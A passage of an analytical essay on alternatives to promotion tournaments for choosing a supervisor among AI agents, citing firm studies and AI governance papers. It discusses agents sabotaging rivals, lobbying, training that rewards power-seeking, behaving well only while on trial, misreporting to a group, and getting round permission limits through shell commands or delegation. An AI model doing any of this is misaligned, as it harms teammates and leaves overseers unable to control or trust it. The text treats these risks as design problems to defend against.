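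Promoting the best performers stayed clearly better than seniority and random choice when jobs changed gradually. When jobs changed sharply, performance fell further after promotion and the firm's gains levelled off sooner. Seniority and random choice ended near 0.5 in both cases, the average for a worker with randomly drawn skills in any job.

### A fixed standard

A developer can promote any agent that reaches a set score instead of ranking the agents. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a framework from Google DeepMind, would use such a threshold for permissions, so an agent whose reputation exceeds a trusted level could have standing access to data and tools for routine, reversible tasks. Lowering a rival's score doesn't help an agent meet a fixed standard, so agents have no reason to sabotage each other as long as every agent that passes is promoted.

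If there is only one post, agents again have a reason to compete with each other. Suppose five coding agents each solve 60% of such tasks in the long run, and an agent must solve at least 12 out of 20 to qualify. Exactly one agent will qualify only about 8% of the time, and two or more will qualify 91% of the time. If the developer then picks the highest scorer, the rule becomes a tournament. If the developer raises the standard to 15, nobody will qualify about half the time. The developer could keep the current supervisor when nobody qualifies, or create as many teams as there are qualified agents.

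Agents also have an incentive to choose easy work when they are judged by a fixed standard. *Intelligent AI Delegation* warns that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. Giving every candidate the same tasks prevents this, but a coding standard still doesn't measure how well an agent supervises others.

### A lottery among the top scorers

The best-known support for lotteries comes from an earlier simulation by Pluchino, Rapisarda and Garofalo (2009), in a paper also called *The Peter Principle Revisited*. They modelled a firm with 160 posts on six levels. Workers leave when they reach 60 or their competence falls below 4 out of 10, and the firm fills each vacancy from the level below. The simulation covers two cases. In one, a promoted worker keeps roughly the same competence, and in the other, competence in the new job is drawn at random. The table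 shows how much the firm's efficiency changed under each promotion rule.

| Whom the firm promotes | Competence carries over | Competence is a fresh draw |
|---|---|---|
| The best worker | +9% | −10% |
| The worst worker | −5% | +12% |
| A random worker | +2% | +1% |
| The best 47% of the time, otherwise the worst | +1.5% | +1.5% |

Pluchino and colleagues recommend random promotion or the mixed rule for a firm that doesn't know which assumption is true. Their *Efficient Promotion Strategies in Hierarchical Organizations* (2011) reports that the result still holds in a more realistic organisation.

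The table supports the lottery as a way to guard against a loss, but not as a way to get the highest expected gain. Promoting the best worker has the highest expected gain if the chance that competence carries over is above about 61%, and promoting the worst does if the chance is below that.

The losses also depend on promoted workers leaving their old jobs. If competence in the new job is unrelated to competence in the old one, promoting the best worker takes someone good out of one job and puts someone of average expected competence into another. But a developer can copy an AI agent, or let it keep its old job as AGORA does, so the team can keep its best coder when that coder becomes supervisor.

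Berger, Osterloh and colleagues (2020), in *How to prevent leadership hubris?*, tested a lottery restricted to the top scorers. The University of Basel introduced a similar rule in 1718, when influential families controlled its professorships. In the experiment, 864 students in groups of six answered 30 general-knowledge questions. The top scorer became leader in a third of the groups. In another third, the computer chose the leader at random from all six members, and in the rest it chose at random from the top three.

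The leader then chose how to divide money among the group. An equal split gave everyone 210 units. The most selfish split gave the leader 370 and the others 10 each, which cut the group's total from 1,260 to 420. Among leaders who had overestimated their scores, 11 of the 28 chosen for having the top score took one of the two selfish options, compared with 6 of the 17 picked at random and 3 of the 25 drawn at random from the top three. Berger and colleagues conclude that winning on merit encourages overconfident people to abuse power, and that some luck in the selection restrains them.

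However, the lottery did not make leaders as a whole much less selfish. The regression results imply that 15 of the 48 top scorers chose a selfish option, as did 13 of the 48 leaders drawn from the top three. Among leaders who had not overestimated themselves, those drawn from the top three chose selfishly more often (10 of 23) than top scorers did (4 of 20). The lottery also selected less competent leaders. Top scorers had answered about seven more questions correctly than their followers, while leaders drawn from the top three had answered only about three and a half more.

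It is unclear whether an AI agent behaves differently after learning that it won on merit, but a developer can avoid the issue by not telling the agent. A lottery among the top three finishers has clearer effects on the contest itself. If agents A and B will both finish in the top three, neither gains by sabotaging the other. Agent D can still gain by pushing C out of third place, but it gains only a one-in-three chance of the post. In training, the lottery weakens the link between a habit that wins contests and the reward for promotion.

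Drawing the supervisor from the top three instead of promoting the winner sacrifices less performance when luck already has more influence on the contest. In the earlier example of agents whose success rates vary around 60%, it lowers the supervisor's average long-run success rate by about 1.2 percentage points after 20 tasks and 2.5 after 200.

*DynaHMRC* reports the closest test on AI, in which robots vote for a leader. Replacing half of the votes at random barely changed the robots' success on tasks that stayed the same throughout. This may only mean that the choice of leader mattered little on those tasks.

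### Taking turns

Rotating the post in a fixed order removes the contest, so agents have no reason to sabotage rivals or lobby for the post. Training can't favour control-seekers through promotion if every agent holds the post equally often. The developer gets an average supervisor, which matters little when the agents are alike but a lot when one of them leads badly. Each handover also loses whatever the outgoing supervisor knew but didn't write down.

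A contest can be combined with a term limit, which reduces the value of winning and gives the winner less time to secure its position. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes permissions that expire. In its example, an owner, Alice, lets an agent trade up to $50,000 between two set times. The permission expires automatically, and Alice can also revoke it early. If a supervisor's powers worked this way, they would end on a set date unless someone decided to renew them.

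Short terms can make a team unstable, because the post would change hands by luck among agents of similar ability. *Intelligent AI Delegation* anticipates a similar problem with tasks that bounce between marginally qualified agents, and suggests cooldown periods before agents can bid again. A bad choice could also do harm before the next contest, since a rule like AGORA's does not check the new chair.

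Some evidence suggests that a replaceable leader helps. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, agents harvest a shared resource that regrows each cycle, and the group fails if they take too much. Groups that elected a leader every cycle did better than groups with a fixed leader or none, and survived 128.6% longer than leaderless ones. But the designers had given some fixed leaders a competitive character, whereas voters could choose group-minded candidates, so the advantage may come from better selection rather than limited terms.

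### A supervisor from outside the contest

A developer can also consider agents from outside the team. Chan (1996) argues in *External Recruitment versus Internal Promotion* that, in human firms, outside candidates lower each insider's chance of promotion and so weaken the incentive to work. A larger prize could restore that incentive but might also provoke office politics. Chan suggests handicapping outsiders, which would explain why firms tend to hire them only when they are much better than the insiders.

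*External Recruitment as an Incentive Device* (Chen, 2005) finds that outside competition makes sabotage less worthwhile. Adding one equally strong outsider to a contest between two teammates halves the value of sabotage relative to work, because the teammates can't sabotage the outsider.

Evidence from firms fits parts of this account. In *External Recruitment and Intrafirm Mobility* (2006), Chan found support in a US financial corporation's personnel records for the prediction that successful outside candidates are more able and more likely to be promoted again. *Internal job candidates have a leg up* (University of Texas at Austin, 2023) reports that employees work harder just before a promotion decision, and that managers often prefer them to more skilled outsiders. It adds that those promoted kept up their effort afterwards to thank the manager, a reason that an agent with no memory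 of its promotion would not have.

Bidwell's *Paying More to Get Less* found that external hires initially earned about 18% more than promoted workers. Drawing on theories about firm-specific skills, the paper also predicts that external hires perform worse at first. An AI supervisor from outside the team has a similar disadvantage if it lacks the team's notes, but a developer can copy them to it in seconds. Choosing outsiders can also weaken the incentive to work for promotion, but this matters less for AI agents, because the hope of promotion hasn't been shown to make them work harder.

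The outsider can be an algorithm instead of a language model. *Multi-LLM Collaborative Alignment via Stackelberg Games* (2026) compares Google's Gemini with a short algorithm called EXP3 as leaders that choose the instructions on which other models train. EXP3 chooses instructions with probabilities that it adjusts according to the models' win rates, so it is immune to flattery but vulnerable to anything that distorts those rates. With the same training method, EXP3's models scored 36.4% on GPQA against 26.3% for Gemini's, and 64.3% against 58.1% on the coding benchmark MBPP. They also scored far higher on AlpacaEval and tied with Gemini's on TruthfulQA. However, the Gemini runs were a pilot, and choosing training instructions is a small part of what a supervisor does.

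### A trial in the role

A trial tests candidates in the job they would do. Each candidate leads a team on tasks that no candidate has seen, and the developer appoints the one whose team does best. Firms can usually try only one manager at a time, and the staff remember the last one. Lattimer and colleagues point out that developers can roll back, replay and fork agents, so every candidate could lead a copy of the same team.

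Those copies should not be candidates. If B worked under A during A's trial, B could improve its chances by working badly. The trial is still a contest, so a model could still learn to seek the post if training rewards the winner. An agent may also behave well only while it is on trial.

A short trial can identify a bad supervisor but can't reliably find the best one. Suppose one candidate's team solves 65% of tasks in the long run and another's solves 45%. The gap is twice the standard error once each team has attempted about 50 tasks. If the second team solves 60%, each team needs about 750 tasks, or fewer if the two teams tend to fail on the same ones. A coding contest takes less compute because only one agent attempts each task. A developer could use the contest to choose two or three finalists and run the trial only on them.

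Rajguru and colleagues simulated a firm with a rule similar to a trial period: promoted workers returned to their old level if their performance fell by 5% or more. The rule beat promotion by merit alone when jobs changed sharply. But it compares workers with their own past performance instead of with other candidates. A worker whose performance fell from 0.86 to 0.80 would lose the post, although a random replacement would average only 0.5. Real scores also depend partly on luck, which the model leaves out, so regression to the mean alone could trigger the rule and reverse many good appointments.

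Training after promotion also helped in the simulation. It raised each worker's skill *C* by *C* × (1 − *C*), which takes a management skill of 0.3 to 0.51 and helps middling workers most. A developer can also train an agent to lead, as Estornell and colleagues did, instead of relying on a contest to find one that can already lead.

### Changing what the post brings

If an agent earns no extra reward for becoming supervisor, training doesn't directly reinforce attempts to get the post. Developers can arrange this by giving every member of a team the same reward for the team's results. An agent that breaks a teammate's code then lowers its own reward. An agent may still learn to take charge, but only where doing so improves the results.

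However, shared rewards make it hard to tell who contributed what. In a team of five, a careless agent gets the same reward as the one that corrected its mistakes, so training needs more attempts to distinguish them. Among people, shared pay also weakens the incentive to work, since each member of a five-person team receives only a fifth of what their extra effort earns.

A developer can reward good workers without putting them in charge. An agent that codes well could get harder tasks, more compute or fewer checks on its own work, while the developer fills the supervisory post separately. *Intelligent AI Delegation* describes graduated authority of this kind. This approach keeps coding scores out of decisions about supervision, but the developer has to run a second evaluation to choose supervisors, and agents can still sabotage each other to win the other rewards.

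Candidates that expect to supervise badly are less likely to take the post if failure would cost them money. *Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes that an agent put up a financial stake before it starts a task. The client can challenge the result by posting a matching bond, and a panel of human experts or AI agents settles disputes that software can't. Suppose a supervisor's post is worth 2 to its holder, who loses a stake of 5 if the team misses its target. A candidate that would miss the target 10% of the time can expect to gain 1.5, while one that would miss it half the time can expect to lose 0.5 and should decline.

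This works only if agents can judge their own ability and respond to the risk of losing their stake. Losing money doesn't matter to an agent whose developer pays its bills, but a training program can subtract points instead. An agent that wants power for some later purpose might accept the loss, so a high stake could leave only such agents willing to serve.

### Narrowing the post

The developer can limit the supervisor's powers, whichever agent gets the post. *Leadership as Coordination Control* (2026) cites research on human teams in which a leader adds value only by supplying a function that the team lacks. If tests already catch bad code, for instance, a supervisor of coders may not need the power to reject work. That power lowered the quality of reports in Agachan and colleagues' experiment.

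*Overlaying Governance* (2026) distinguishes full delegation, delegation of only some actions, and delegation that applies only under set conditions. A new supervisor could start with the power to assign tasks, then receive a compute budget after several good batches. The developer can stop at each step. Withholding the power to remove agents also makes the prize smaller, which is better in Lazear's model when sabotage is possible. However, the supervisor may see a problem it has no power to fix.

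An agent may still be able to do what its restrictions are meant to prevent. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) examined three coding agents, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and the open-source OpenCode. For each of 599 sensitive outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the workspace, it identified which participants would have to act together to cause it. OpenCode's planning mode restricts ordinary file editing, but the agent can still run shell commands or delegate to an agent that edits. It could therefore bring about the same 537 outcomes without anyone's approval as it could in normal mode.

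Required reviews divided authority. In Codex's two modes with approval, 279 of 597 achievable outcomes needed both the agent and a reviewer, while in full-access mode the agent could achieve all 599 alone. Adding a model as reviewer to Gemini CLI's default mode raised the average number of participants needed from 1.86 to 2.84 without reducing what the system could do. But adding a subagent often just gave another agent the same powers as its parent. The measure counts a reviewer even if it approves everything, so it shows only who could block an action.

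A supervisor's powers need the same analysis, because a supervisor that can't rewrite a worker's instructions might instead start a new worker with different ones. *L3M* (2026), a system for running agents, lets an agent grant permissions to the agents it creates but never to itself, which closes the most direct route to more power.

The power to score the next contest matters most for the tournament. *Intelligent AI Delegation* lists the threat of "reputation sabotage", in which a client reports false failures to drive out a competitor. A supervisor could do the same to its likely successors. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) would keep the rules for evaluating agents in a store that the agents can't write to, and require two people to approve changes. The decisive facts would also come from components other than the agent being evaluated. Handing the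 scoring to a second agent is weaker protection. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) notes that dividing duties degenerates into self-approval when agents can approve one another's requests.

Records make sabotage and favouritism easier to detect, as long as the supervisor doesn't write them. In the harvesting simulation, only the leader saw the true figures, and it could misreport them to the group. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a system that checks each proposed action against the agent's permissions, its owner's rules and the effects declared by the target site, then issues a signed receipt. Like any log, the receipt doesn't show the supervisor's reasons for an action.

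### Leaving appointment and removal to people

Current frameworks mostly leave the choice of supervisor to people, and several recent designs would keep it that way. L3M requires human approval for some actions, such as publishing a new agent persona. *AgentCity* (2026) proposes that agents make rules, software carries them out and humans settle disputes.

But people have limited attention, and giving them discretion invites the lobbying Milgrom described. *Intelligent AI Delegation* warns that overseers who get too many requests may approve them without thinking, and that a person without real control may be there only to take the blame. A developer could reduce both problems by having a script nominate a supervisor and a person confirm or veto the nomination.

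A supervisor sometimes has to be removed faster than a person can act. The same framework would cancel an agent's permissions automatically if its reputation suddenly fell. If a supervisor is judged by team results, however, a subordinate could trigger this by deliberately failing its own tasks. Automatic suspension followed by a human decision would be safer than automatic replacement by the next in line.

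Most of this work has not yet compared outcomes. Chen and colleagues measured the authority that existing products grant, and L3M enforces its rules in software. *AESP* (2026), which maps DeepMind's framework onto its own protocol for agents that handle money, describes the framework as conceptual and open in its implementation. No known experiment has compared any of these controls with a promotion tournament among AI agents. The effects in the table below therefore come mainly from the models, the human studies and the logic of each rule.

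| Alternative | Poor selection | Sabotage | Lobbying | Trained power-seeking | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed standard | Excludes weak workers, not weak supervisors | Removes the motive if all who pass get a post | Still possible if a judge sets scores | Remains if promotion earns reward | Several agents pass, or none |
| Lottery among top scorers | Slightly worse workers | Less to gain, mostly near the cut-off | Less to gain | Weaker link between habits and reward | Some ability |
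| Rotation in a fixed order | No selection | No motive | No motive | No reward for seeking the post | Bad supervisors get turns; handovers lose knowledge |
| Supervisor from outside | Depends on how the developer tests outsiders | Little or nothing to gain | Moves to whoever picks the outsider | Team members can't earn the post | Unfamiliarity with the work |
| Trial in the role | Measures supervision directly | Prevented by using separate copies as workers | Possible if a model judges results | Remains if winning earns reward | Many extra team runs |
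| Shared reward for team results | No direct effect | Lowers the saboteur's own reward | Less to gain | Rewards control only if it helps the team | Harder to credit individuals |
| Costly post | Deters agents that expect to fail | Smaller prize | Smaller prize | Smaller reward for control | May deter good candidates |
| Separate advancement for workers | Keeps work scores out of the choice | Moves to the other rewards | Moves to the other rewards | Rewards work without control | A second evaluation |
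| Narrower powers | Limits the damage | Smaller prize | Harder to protect the post | Less control to gain | Some problems go unfixed |
| Appointment by people | Depends on their information | Little direct effect | People can be lobbied | Remains if appointment earns reward | Human time and attention |
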